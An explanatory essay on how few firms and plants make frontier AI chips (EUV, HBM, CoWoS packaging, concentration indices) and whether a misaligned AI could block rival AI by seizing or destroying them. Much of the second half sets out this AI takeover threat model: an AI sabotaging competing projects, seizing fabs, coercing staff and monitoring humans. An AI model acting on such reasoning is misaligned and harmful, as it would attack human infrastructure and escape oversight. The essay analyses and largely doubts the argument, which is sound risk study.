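# How few firms and plants make frontier AI chips, and whether losing them would halt AI

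## How a frontier AI chip is made, and by whom

A frontier accelerator is a processor package from the newest generations, built to train and run the largest AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips first used for video games that also suit neural networks). A handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands do nearly all of the difficult work of making accelerators. This concerns people who study AI risk because a hostile actor, in particular a misaligned AI trying to prevent rivals, might be able to end the supply of new chips by seizing or destroying only a few plants. Whether it could depends on what each firm contributes and who else could do the same work.

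The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, describes the industry in layers. Chip designers and manufacturers form the core, with suppliers of materials and equipment upstream and firms that build server racks and run data centres downstream. The OECD finds high barriers to entry at each layer, and often only a few suppliers.

### From a design to a finished wafer

No company makes an accelerator from start to finish. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for printing chip patterns, describes three kinds of chip company in *How microchips are made*. Integrated manufacturers, such as Intel and Samsung, both design and make chips. Foundries, the largest of which is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make chips under contract from other firms' designs. "Fabless" companies only design chips.

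The four leading American designers that the research group Epoch AI tracks in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. All four are fabless, meaning that they design accelerators but own no chip factory. Their designs are data describing billions of transistors (electronic switches) and the wires between them. A consultant whom the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes in *Slowing Moore's Law* estimated in 2012 that a complex chip for the next generation of factories would cost $200 million to $500 million to design. The same consultant listed what a move to a new manufacturing process involved, including new libraries of circuit blocks, test chips and a slow build-up of volume. So although a design is easy to copy, engineers cannot simply send it to a different factory for production.

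The factory, called a fab, makes chips on silicon wafers, which are thin discs with room for many copies of the chip. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, lists the main operations as deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. All but packaging happen in the fab. Machines first deposit a thin film over the wafer and coat it with resist, a material that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist. Part of the resist then washes away, and etching removes the film this exposes. On some layers the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon (ionization), which changes how well it conducts. This step turns the patterned silicon into transistors, according to ASML's *Semiconductor manufacturing process steps*. The fab then removes the remaining resist and starts the next layer.

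A modern chip can have up to 100 such layers, and each must line up with the one below to within nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). ASML describes hundreds of steps taking up to four months in one guide and thousands of steps in another, presumably because the two count steps differently. Dust is a problem throughout, so most chipmakers allow no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre of cleanroom air, and none larger, compared with about 10,000 dust particles in a clean modern hospital.

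### What "5 nanometres" means

Chips that compute are called logic chips, as distinct from memory chips. Leading-edge logic here means processors made with the newest manufacturing processes, the 5-nanometre class and below. The industry names each generation of process, or "node", by a length, which used to match the size of actual features on the chip. In the mid-1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law*, a 0.35-micrometre process could draw features as fine as 0.35 micrometres, and the name roughly matched the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off.

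*The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article by the journalist Samuel Moore for the same magazine, traces how node names stopped matching the sizes of chip features. Chipmakers had made everything about 30 percent smaller with each generation, which roughly halved a circuit's area, since 0.7 times 0.7 is about a half. Then they began to shrink gates faster than the rest, and the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates shrank more slowly, while the numbers in the node names kept falling at the old rate. When Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22 nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long. By the time of the 5 nm node, the industry's road map gave a distance of 48 nm from one gate to the next and 36 nm from one wire to the next.

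Node names put processes in order, but they give a buyer little help in comparing one firm's "3 nm" with another's. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who leads one of the efforts to replace the system, told Moore that the node number had come to have "absolutely no meaning", which is a little too strong here. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the same complaint about the names but adds that a smaller number still goes with more advanced chipmaking.

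The order matters because accelerators keep moving to newer processes. Nvidia planned to ship its Rubin generation, which uses the 3 nm process, from the second half of 2026. Epoch AI notes that AI chips will take up more of the newest capacity at 3 nm.

### Why fine patterns need extreme ultraviolet light

Printing a small pattern with light is a bit like drawing a thin line with a thick pen. ASML gives the rule that governs how thin the line can be, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

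CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot physically go below 0.25. To print smaller features, an engineer needs a shorter wavelength, a higher NA or a smaller k₁.

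Before EUV, the best machines used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Their optics reach an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. With k₁ at its floor of 0.25, the formula gives a limit of about 36 nm. The real machines reach 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*, so they have little room to improve.

EUV lithography prints with light of 13.5 nm. Standard EUV machines have much weaker optics than DUV machines, with an NA of 0.33, but the shorter wavelength more than compensates. The formula's limit drops to about 10 nm, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the practical limit at 13 nm. The wires on a 5 nm chip repeat every 36 nm, which, split evenly, leaves about 18 nm for each wire and 18 nm for each gap. These widths are well above the smallest that EUV can print in a single exposure, but less than half the smallest that DUV can.

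To make EUV light, the machine drops beads of molten tin about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across. One laser pulse flattens each bead, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. ASML spent more than €6 billion and 17 years developing EUV, and no other company sells EUV machines.

Leading-edge chips need EUV mostly for economic reasons, though ASML has an obvious interest in the question. A fab can print a fine pattern with coarse light by splitting the pattern over several masks (the plates that carry it) and exposing the wafer several times, as Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es describe in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of error. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, repeated DUV printing can reach the 7 nm node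 and even 5 nm, but it takes up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm. Sastry and colleagues likewise record the view that high-end chips can be made without EUV, at a significant loss of efficiency.

A leading-edge fab needs both EUV machines and the older DUV ones. Even at TSMC's 3 nm node, EUV prints only a handful of the most critical layers, and DUV prints most of the rest. Makers of the most advanced memory also use EUV, so an accelerator's processor and memory both depend on the same Dutch supplier.

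### Memory beside the processor

A trained neural network is stored as a very long list of numbers. To use it, the processor has to fetch those numbers from memory, then multiply and add them. An accelerator has so many multiplying units that fetching often limits its speed. In that case, a faster processor just spends more time idle. In 2020, Moore was already calling the connection between memory and logic a major bottleneck.

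Moving more data per second takes more wires or faster signals on each wire, and short distances help with both. In an ordinary computer, the memory sits on separate modules some centimetres from the processor, connected by a modest number of wires across the circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of vertically joined memory chips right beside the processor, connected to it by a very large number of short wires. The chips in the stack are DRAM, the usual main memory of computers, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The amount in each accelerator is rising fast. Epoch AI gives 141 gigabytes for Nvidia's H200 and 288 for its later B300.

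The processor and the memory come from different fabs, often run by different firms. A conventional package mounts a chip on a small board of resin and copper, whose wires are much too coarse to connect the processor to its memory. Advanced packaging joins the chips in one package with very dense wiring. Most frontier accelerators use TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The processor and the HBM stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries only wiring. Because the interposer is silicon, TSMC can use chipmaking methods to print far finer wires than a resin board allows. The assembly then goes onto an ordinary substrate, which connects it to the rest of the system.

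Some designers avoid the problem by keeping memory on the processor itself. Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from a large slab of silicon, and the version that Moore described relied entirely on memory within that slab. This on-chip memory takes up more space than DRAM because it needs six transistors for each bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. Mainstream designs still use HBM.

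### Test, assembly and the server

After a finished package passes testing, contract manufacturers mount it on boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) also lists Amkor and SPIL, two specialists in packaging and testing, as partners in its American production. Nvidia's Blackwell system joins 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in one liquid-cooled rack with about 600,000 components.

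The table lists the main firms at each stage, meaning a production step that every accelerator must go through. It also includes EUV machines, although they are equipment and not strictly a stage. The country listed is where the firm is based, but several of these firms also run plants abroad.

| Stage | What happens | Main firms and home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (United States) |
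| Lithography equipment | Supplies the EUV machines that print the finest layers | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Leading-edge logic | A fab makes the processor on silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers produce and stack DRAM chips | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced packaging | Processor and memory go into one package | TSMC (Taiwan) |
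| Further packaging and test | Specialists package and check chips | Amkor (United States), SPIL (Taiwan) |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers build boards and racks | Hon Hai, Wistron (Taiwan), Fabrinet (Thailand) |

The table's row for leading-edge logic includes Samsung and Intel because they can work at the leading edge. Epoch AI, which looks only at AI chips, names only TSMC. Nvidia's annual report lists both TSMC and Samsung as sources of wafers, but it covers all of the company's products, including graphics cards for games. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* reports that Intel qualified the newest EUV machines for some layers of its 18A process in 2026, which strengthens the case for including it.

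### Why so few firms remain

More companies used to make the most advanced chips. A 2012 presentation that Branwen cites lists 20 manufacturers at the older 130 nm node and five at 22/20 nm. By 2020, Moore found, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still pursuing the last few nodes.

The obvious cause is the cost of a new fab. By Branwen's figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 Sanjay Jha, then chief executive of the American foundry GlobalFoundries, estimated that a fab capable of 7 nm would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and one capable of 5 nm $14 billion to $18 billion. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in 2018.

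The high price of a fab does not by itself keep firms out. Rock's law, an industry saying, holds that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years, but it failed for a while around 2000. The consultancy VLSI Research found that a fab in 2003 cost the same $2 billion as in the late 1990s and turned out more wafers. A 2003 article quoted by Branwen pointed out that even a $100 billion fab would make sense if its transistors were cheap enough. But an expensive fab needs enough orders to spread its cost over many chips. Suppose the world's orders for a new process would fill one $15 billion fab. If two firms each build one and split the orders, each chip has to carry twice the building cost, and neither firm can match the price a single full fab would charge. The number of firms that can survive at a node therefore depends on how many fabs customers can keep busy, and fabs have been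 getting more expensive.

Costs also tend to fall as a manufacturer's total output grows, a pattern known as the experience curve, and Branwen cites a study that found it in about sixty products and technologies. Quality can improve with volume too. Engineers in Princeton choosing vacuum tubes for one of the first computers in the 1940s found that ordinary tubes from large production runs were often more reliable than premium tubes sold for long life. Such improvements matter a great deal to a chipmaker because a wafer can be ruined at any of the many steps in the process. The firm with the most orders finds and fixes faults soonest, which brings it more orders.

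Much of what a chipmaker learns is never written down in a form that others could buy. Branwen says this experience is in "your facilities & humans", meaning the tuned plant and the teams that run it. His evidence comes from manufacturing as a whole and does not measure how much a chipmaker would lose if its staff left. But it fits Sastry and colleagues' description of the leading edge, where entry barriers are high and supply is difficult to increase quickly. A newcomer can buy the same machines from ASML that TSMC uses, but it would lack TSMC's years of experience running them.

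## The argument that a few losses would stop frontier AI

Since so few firms can do the hardest steps of making an accelerator, and since a newcomer would need years to learn them, it is tempting to conclude that a hostile AI could prevent any competitor by taking a small number of plants out of use. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. An AI that had gained power would want to stop humans from building a rival AI.
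2. A rival would need new frontier accelerators.
3. All new frontier accelerators pass through a few firms.
4. Those firms do the work at few sites.
5. Nothing could replace the lost sites in time to matter.
6. The AI could remove the sites faster than people could respond.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 26 percent. They are not independent, though. An AI strong enough to take plants from several firms before anyone reacts is probably strong enough to deal with a rival in some other way, so evidence that it could act quickly may also be evidence that it would not need to take the plants.

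Published figures can largely settle the three premises about firms, sites and replacement. The evidence on the first two premises, which are about how an AI would behave and what it takes to build one, is mostly reasoning and extrapolation.

### Where the argument came from

Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* is an early version of this argument, although Branwen credits a writer named Berglas with an informal proposal from around 2009. Branwen argues that changes in Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, affect which kinds of software people can create, including AI. He also argues that the chip industry is physically very centralised and that its plants are highly vulnerable, though not to small groups such as terrorists. He concludes that whoever can affect the plants can steer Moore's law.

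Branwen compares the industry to a bow tie. Many skills, tools and materials go in at one side, many products come out at the other, and everything passes through the fabs, the knot in the middle. He argues that if all research stopped, chip prices would fall a little and then level off. If research continued but the fabs were gone, engineers would still know how to make chips but could only produce them in small, expensive batches.

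He wanted to know whether global regulation of fabs could delay brain emulation, software that copies a human brain in enough detail to think as it does. He was not writing about AI as people now build it. He cites estimates that emulation would take between 10^18 and 10^43 operations per second. That range is too wide to settle much, but even the low end was then out of reach. He thought AI designed from scratch might need far less computing power, because it could use clever algorithms that evolution never produced. If so, slower hardware would make designed AI more likely to arrive before brain emulation.

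Branwen's claims about fabs may hold, but his essay is awkward to use against AI because he expected designed AI to depend more on ideas than on hardware. Frontier AI has since turned out to need enormous numbers of chips, so his reasoning about fabs is now relevant to the technology he thought would be less affected.

In 2022 a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, imagined a powerful state alarmed by AI and asked how much would have to be lost to remove 90 or 99 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. The reader also asked whether a halt would matter much, given all the chips already in use. The reply described how heavily the industry depends on Taiwan and how hard it is for a fab to switch to a different kind of chip, but it gave no figure for either question.

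In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, used the same facts for a different purpose. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban the largest training runs (training sets the numbers in a neural network) and restrict some research. It would also require members to keep any sizeable group of AI chips in declared and inspected facilities.

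Under the draft, chip plants would mostly stay open. Inspectors would track new accelerators from processor and memory manufacturing through packaging, testing and installation, and production would stop only where they could not track it. Members could also agree on a yearly cap, so that no country built up the capacity for a quick breakout. Scher and colleagues keep a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring fails or smuggling cannot be prevented. They think monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is narrow and hard to copy in secret.

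David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, went further in April 2026. He proposed that governments dismantle the supply chain, close the factories that make advanced AI chips, and get rid of the chips themselves. Governments would compensate the firms, buy back chips, and check one another's compliance. Krueger presents this as a way to avoid both mass surveillance and a world where anyone can misuse powerful AI. He also fears that governments that fail to cooperate may end up trying to stop AI by force.

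One reader asked Krueger whether he meant to close TSMC entirely. The question is fair, because TSMC also uses its newest processes to make chips for phones and laptops. Krueger had suggested that consumers would lose little except AI, since those devices have not improved much lately. He may be right for as long as people's current devices last, but people would still need to replace them.

### A hostile AI and a lawful shutdown

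MIRI and Krueger rely on the concentration of chipmaking to give governments a means of control. A misaligned AI that wanted no rivals would exploit the same concentration, but it would have a much harder task. Governments that agree to a shutdown can issue orders, send inspectors and take their time. Scher and colleagues, for example, would give each country 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. An AI opposed by every government involved would have to finish before they organised a response, and then keep them from rebuilding.

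| Premise | A hostile AI acting alone | Governments acting by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to stop rivals | The AI must have no cheaper way to handle them | Governments have their own reasons |
| A rival needs new chips | Chips already in use leave a gap | The agreement can cover those chips too |
| Few firms | Essential | Makes monitoring practical |
| Few sites | Essential | Means fewer places to inspect |
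| No replacement in time | Must hold while governments try to rebuild | Must hold only against countries that refuse or cheat |
| Speed | The AI must outrun any response | Months may be acceptable |

The line between a lawful shutdown and a hostile one is not perfectly clear, because Scher and colleagues would let members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project outside the agreement if the project was heading for superintelligence. Still, an argument that a lawful shutdown would work is very weak evidence that a hostile AI could do the same.

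### Would an AI act against rivals?

Several writers say that a superintelligence would eliminate its rivals if it could. MIRI's *The Problem* contains perhaps the clearest statement of this view, under the heading of competition for control. Humans could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. MIRI expects that the first would probably eliminate all rivals if it had an easy way to do so permanently.

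MIRI expects an AI that is good at long, difficult tasks to pursue its goal persistently and treat whatever might interfere as an obstacle, even if it hates no one. MIRI compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces and narrows its opponent's options because doing so helps it win. Another superintelligence would be a much larger obstacle than a human.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gives several reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* why an AI indifferent to people would wipe them out. One is that a civilisation that has produced one superintelligence can produce another, even if humanity on its own might be no match for the first. Soares thinks removing people would be easier than building everything to withstand whatever AI they made next, or than running a monitoring system that they constantly tried to evade. Scher and colleagues also give preventing competing AIs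 as an example of why an AI might cause human extinction on purpose.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the main danger is competition for resources. People destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land, without wishing orangutans harm, and an AI might treat people the same way.

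Books That Slay's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, describes the book's fictional scenario, in which an AI called Sable comes to see competing AI projects as a major threat and sabotages them. Sable cannot yet redesign itself without risking its own goals, so it has an obvious reason to fear a competitor that improves faster. Because the scenario is fictional, it can show that this motive makes sense but not how likely it is.

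These accounts describe an AI acting against people or other AI projects, and the argument extends them to chip plants. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Cutting off the hardware might be less work than watching all those people, but for the argument to hold, it would have to be less work than every other option, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

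The motive also depends on the AI having long-term goals. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, does not find it obvious that a transformative AI would have such goals, and an AI without them would have little reason to care about a rival that might appear years later. MIRI answers that being good at long tasks essentially means working persistently towards a distant result, and that companies are trying hard to build AI that does this. MIRI seems right about the direction of the industry, but this does not show that one lasting goal would govern everything an AI did, which the argument about rivals depends on.

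#### Controlling rivals without touching the plants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that containing humanity would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources. He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested that several superintelligent AI police could watch each human without using much energy compared with what that person's own body uses.

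Nobody can check such figures, and Christiano offers his as rough guesses. If he is even approximately right, though, a very powerful AI would not need to remove chip plants. It could let them run and monitor what people did with the chips, much as human inspectors would under MIRI's treaty. Soares objects that people would try to subvert the monitoring, but it is hard to see why they would succeed against an AI that can already overcome every government.

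An AI with a large enough lead might not even need to watch for rivals. MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do. One week would give it about 200 years of scientific thought, and a rival that arrived six months later would face an AI with roughly 5,000 years of thinking behind it. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow this down, and a second superintelligence might also improve quickly once it existed. Even so, if the first AI is as formidable as MIRI assumes, a latecomer would be less of a threat to it.

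The motive is stronger for a weaker AI. Christiano grants that such an AI might find it hard to remove the threat from humans without killing them. He also thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days in such a conflict could decide who gets most of the resources. An AI in that position would have good reason to deny chips to its competitors. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares also use their story to argue that an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" could defeat humanity because it would be fast and could copy itself.

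But a weaker AI, though it has more reason to take chip plants from several firms in several countries, would find that harder to do. A stronger AI would have easier alternatives. It is unclear whether there is a range of ability in between where an AI could remove the plants and would still have reason to, or how wide that range is. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

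#### The AI would need chips too

Destroying the chip plants would hold back the AI that did it as well as its rival, because both would run on the same accelerators. MIRI itself notes that giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many GPUs. An AI that wanted to run more copies of itself or train a better successor would therefore want more chips, and it would eventually have to replace the ones it had.

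Seizing the plants would avoid this problem, since the AI could keep the chips for itself. However, it would then have to run some of the most difficult factories in the world, and their staff hold much of the necessary knowledge. AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade the people whose skills it lacked. That would work if all the relevant people cooperated, but getting them all to do so seems much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's own choosing.

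Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. According to The Spectator, their book says a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. MIRI expects it to end that dependence quickly by building machines that copy themselves. It could then presumably make its own chips and would lose little if the existing plants disappeared, but it would also be the very powerful AI that Christiano describes, with many easier ways to handle a rival. If it attacked the plants any earlier, it would damage an industry it still needed.

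So it is plausible that an AI with lasting goals would want to stop rivals, but it doesn't follow that it would want to remove chip plants. That would follow if the AI could not monitor its rivals, did not expect to stay ahead of them, and could do without new chips for a long time.

### Could a rival do without new chips?

The case for the second premise rests on how AI has improved so far. Scher and colleagues write that recent advances have come mainly from using more computing power in training. If that continues, anyone who cannot get new accelerators will fall behind those who can. But a halt in production would not remove the accelerators already in use.

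Data centres already contain a large number of AI chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100, an earlier Nvidia accelerator. Many of these data centres were publicly reported. Scher and colleagues calculated that sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take just under three hours to perform 10^24 operations, the most that the treaty would allow for training a new model. In a hundred days they would perform about 8.6 × 10^26, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about 200 times.

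The existing stock of chips is large enough for a rival to make very serious attempts to challenge an AI that had already gained power. It might not be enough for the rival to succeed, because nobody knows how much computing that would take.

The 2022 forum reader offered a way to estimate the effect of a halt. If the computing power of new chips doubled every 18 months, each 18-month period's output would equal everything made before it. The earlier periods would have produced a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of that amount, which adds up to the whole. At that rate, if production stopped today, the world would have half as much computing power after 18 months as it would otherwise have had, and a quarter as much after three years. The reader doubted that growth was so fast. At any rate of growth, a halt would deprive a would-be rival of future chips but not of the ones it already has.

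Those chips would not last forever. Scher and colleagues put the usual life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years. It is presumably that short partly because owners replace working chips with better ones. If no better chips were on sale, owners would keep the old ones running longer. Some would still fail, so the stock would shrink, but probably more slowly than current replacement rates suggest.

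Better algorithms work in the opposite direction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, training that takes N chips today would take N / 3^t chips after t years, for a run of the same length:

| Years from now | Reduction in computing needed | Chips needed, starting from 100,000 |
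|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | about 33,000 |
| 3 | 27 times | about 3,700 |
| 5 | 243 times | about 410 |
| 10 | about 59,000 times | about 2 |

The last row is hard to believe and is better read as a warning against extrapolating that far. Researchers need accelerators to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage would probably slow this progress. Progress is also uneven. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. Still, even three years of progress at the historical rate would make up for losing most of the stock. The AI in power could use the better algorithms too, so a rival would have to catch up with a system that was also improving.

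A rival could also start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 operations to train by mid-2025, and expect that developers will have openly released many of them. Anyone with a copy could train it further, so the treaty would set a limit ten times lower, at 10^23 operations, for further training of existing models. By the same arithmetic as before, sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach that limit in 73 days. That is far too little training to produce a superintelligence by any known method, but Scher and colleagues evidently think training on this scale is worth limiting.

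Both proposals for a lawful shutdown account for chips already in use. Krueger would remove them along with the factories. Scher and colleagues insist on finding them because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if they are a small share of the total. They also estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary AI infrastructure if both the supply chain and the existing chips were gone. That estimate does not apply to the loss of the factories alone.

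A lack of new accelerators would probably delay or weaken a rival rather than prevent one. An AI that needed only a year or two to secure its position might still gain a lot from slowing everyone else down, if it could manage without new chips itself.

An AI that wanted to rule out a rival would have to deal with the installed chips as well as the plants. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, even with government help. An AI that could find and control nearly all of these chips could probably also control new ones as they arrived, so it would have much less reason to remove the plants.

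## Counting how many losses would stop production

In 2022, a forum reader asked how much would have to be lost to remove 90 or 99 percent of the world's chipmaking, and nobody replied with a number. Published figures such as TSMC's share of advanced packaging or the number of companies that make HBM don't answer the question, because they are about companies, and companies own different numbers of plants. Estimating how many losses would stop production also requires defining what counts as a loss and as a stop in production.

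### Firms, sites and countries

Suppose a single company packages all the world's accelerators at two plants in different countries, and three other companies make all the memory, each at one plant in the same country. Packaging is then more concentrated by number of companies (one against three), while memory is more concentrated by number of countries (one against two), and neither ranking can be worked out from the other.

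Whether to count sites, firms or countries depends on what goes wrong. A fire usually closes one site. A bankruptcy can close every plant a company owns, and a war or an export ban can cut off every plant in a country. The argument about a hostile AI mostly concerns sites, because the AI would have to take plants in particular places out of use, but most of the evidence people give for that argument is about the number of firms or countries.

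Using market shares from about 2020 to 2023, Sastry and colleagues report that several critical steps in making AI chips have fewer than three suppliers. This count is useful to regulators, who deal with companies, but it doesn't show how many plants those suppliers run.

"Stopping production" can also mean either an output halt, in which no new accelerators ship, or a growth halt, in which accelerators still ship but production can no longer expand. Suppose the industry ships 120,000 accelerators a month and would have doubled that rate within a year. After a year-long growth halt, it would be shipping half as many a month as it otherwise would have, but customers would still have received 1.44 million new accelerators. A growth halt would therefore probably not satisfy an AI that wanted to deny chips to a rival.

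Production can fall a long way without stopping. Losing half the packaging capacity would be a disaster for Nvidia's customers, but the other half would still produce accelerators. The strong form of the argument holds only if the loss is complete or nearly complete.

### The concentration index

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares:

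HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one firm's share in percent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has the maximum score of 100², or 10,000. American competition agencies generally call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

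Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. If n firms have equal shares, each has 100/n percent, so the squared shares add up to 10,000/n. The market above is equivalent to about 3.8 equal firms, slightly under four because the shares are uneven.

Piyush Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, calculated or collected this index for many AI inputs. The table gives the three results closest to making an accelerator, from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, with the division added.

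| Product or step | Largest firm's share | HHI | Number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |

The EUV score follows from ASML being the only seller. The packaging score is 90 squared. Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names and leaves out the remainder, so the result is a lower bound, though one firm holding the whole remaining tenth would add only 100 points. An error in the 90 percent would matter more. If TSMC's true share were 85 percent, its square would be 7,225, or about 1.4 equal firms. The 90 percent comes from TrendForce, a market research firm, and Akimitsu warns that several of the chip figures are unaudited analysts' estimates.

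The memory score of 4,174 means the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms. That figure can't be used to work out how many firms would have to stop before HBM ran out, or how much supply would be lost if only the largest stopped. Akimitsu gives only the largest share, but shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would produce exactly this score. In that case, all three firms would have to stop before HBM ran out, and losing just the largest would remove more than half the supply.

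The larger problem for counting losses is that the index counts a firm once even if it has ten plants. If TSMC spread its packaging across ten plants instead of one and kept the same market share, the score would still be 8,100. Akimitsu describes the chokepoints as narrow physical steps and gives "a single packaging line" as an example. That phrase could mislead, because the calculation uses TSMC's market share and not the number of its packaging lines.

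A company can even have a high market share without owning any plants. Akimitsu reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. That share alone would add 7,396 points to an index, not far below the packaging score, but Nvidia owns no chip plants.

Country figures can also be mistaken for firm figures. Akimitsu has no firm-level index for leading-edge logic and instead reports that 92 percent of it is made in Taiwan. The paper's table lists this country share in the same column as a company share, TSMC's 90 percent of packaging. Concentration by country can be much higher than by firm. Among the organisations that develop frontier AI models, the index by firm was around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal developers. The index by country was about 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. The country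 figure rests on only 23 models, but the small sample can't explain a gap this wide.

Competition agencies use the index to judge whether a merger would give a firm too much power over its customers, and none of this makes it faulty for that purpose. Akimitsu argues that for some inputs the danger is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 0.1 percent, but without the input the chip can't be made at all. Studying that kind of loss requires looking at quantities.

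### The scarcest stage sets the output

An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Output over any period is therefore limited by whichever stage can support the fewest accelerators:

Output = the smallest of (logic capacity, memory capacity, packaging capacity)

The rule works only if all three capacities are in the same unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to convert between accelerators and their components, using the size of each processor, the share of chips that work, the number of packages per wafer and the memory in each accelerator. Suppose the memory makers can supply 28.8 million gigabytes a month. That is enough for 100,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, like Nvidia's B300, or about 204,000 of the older H200, which has 141 gigabytes. Memory can become the scarcest stage just because designers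 put more of it in each accelerator, even if no memory plant closes.

The scarcest stage has changed recently, which shows that a list of chokepoints can go out of date within a year. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the constraint. Epoch expects leading-edge logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

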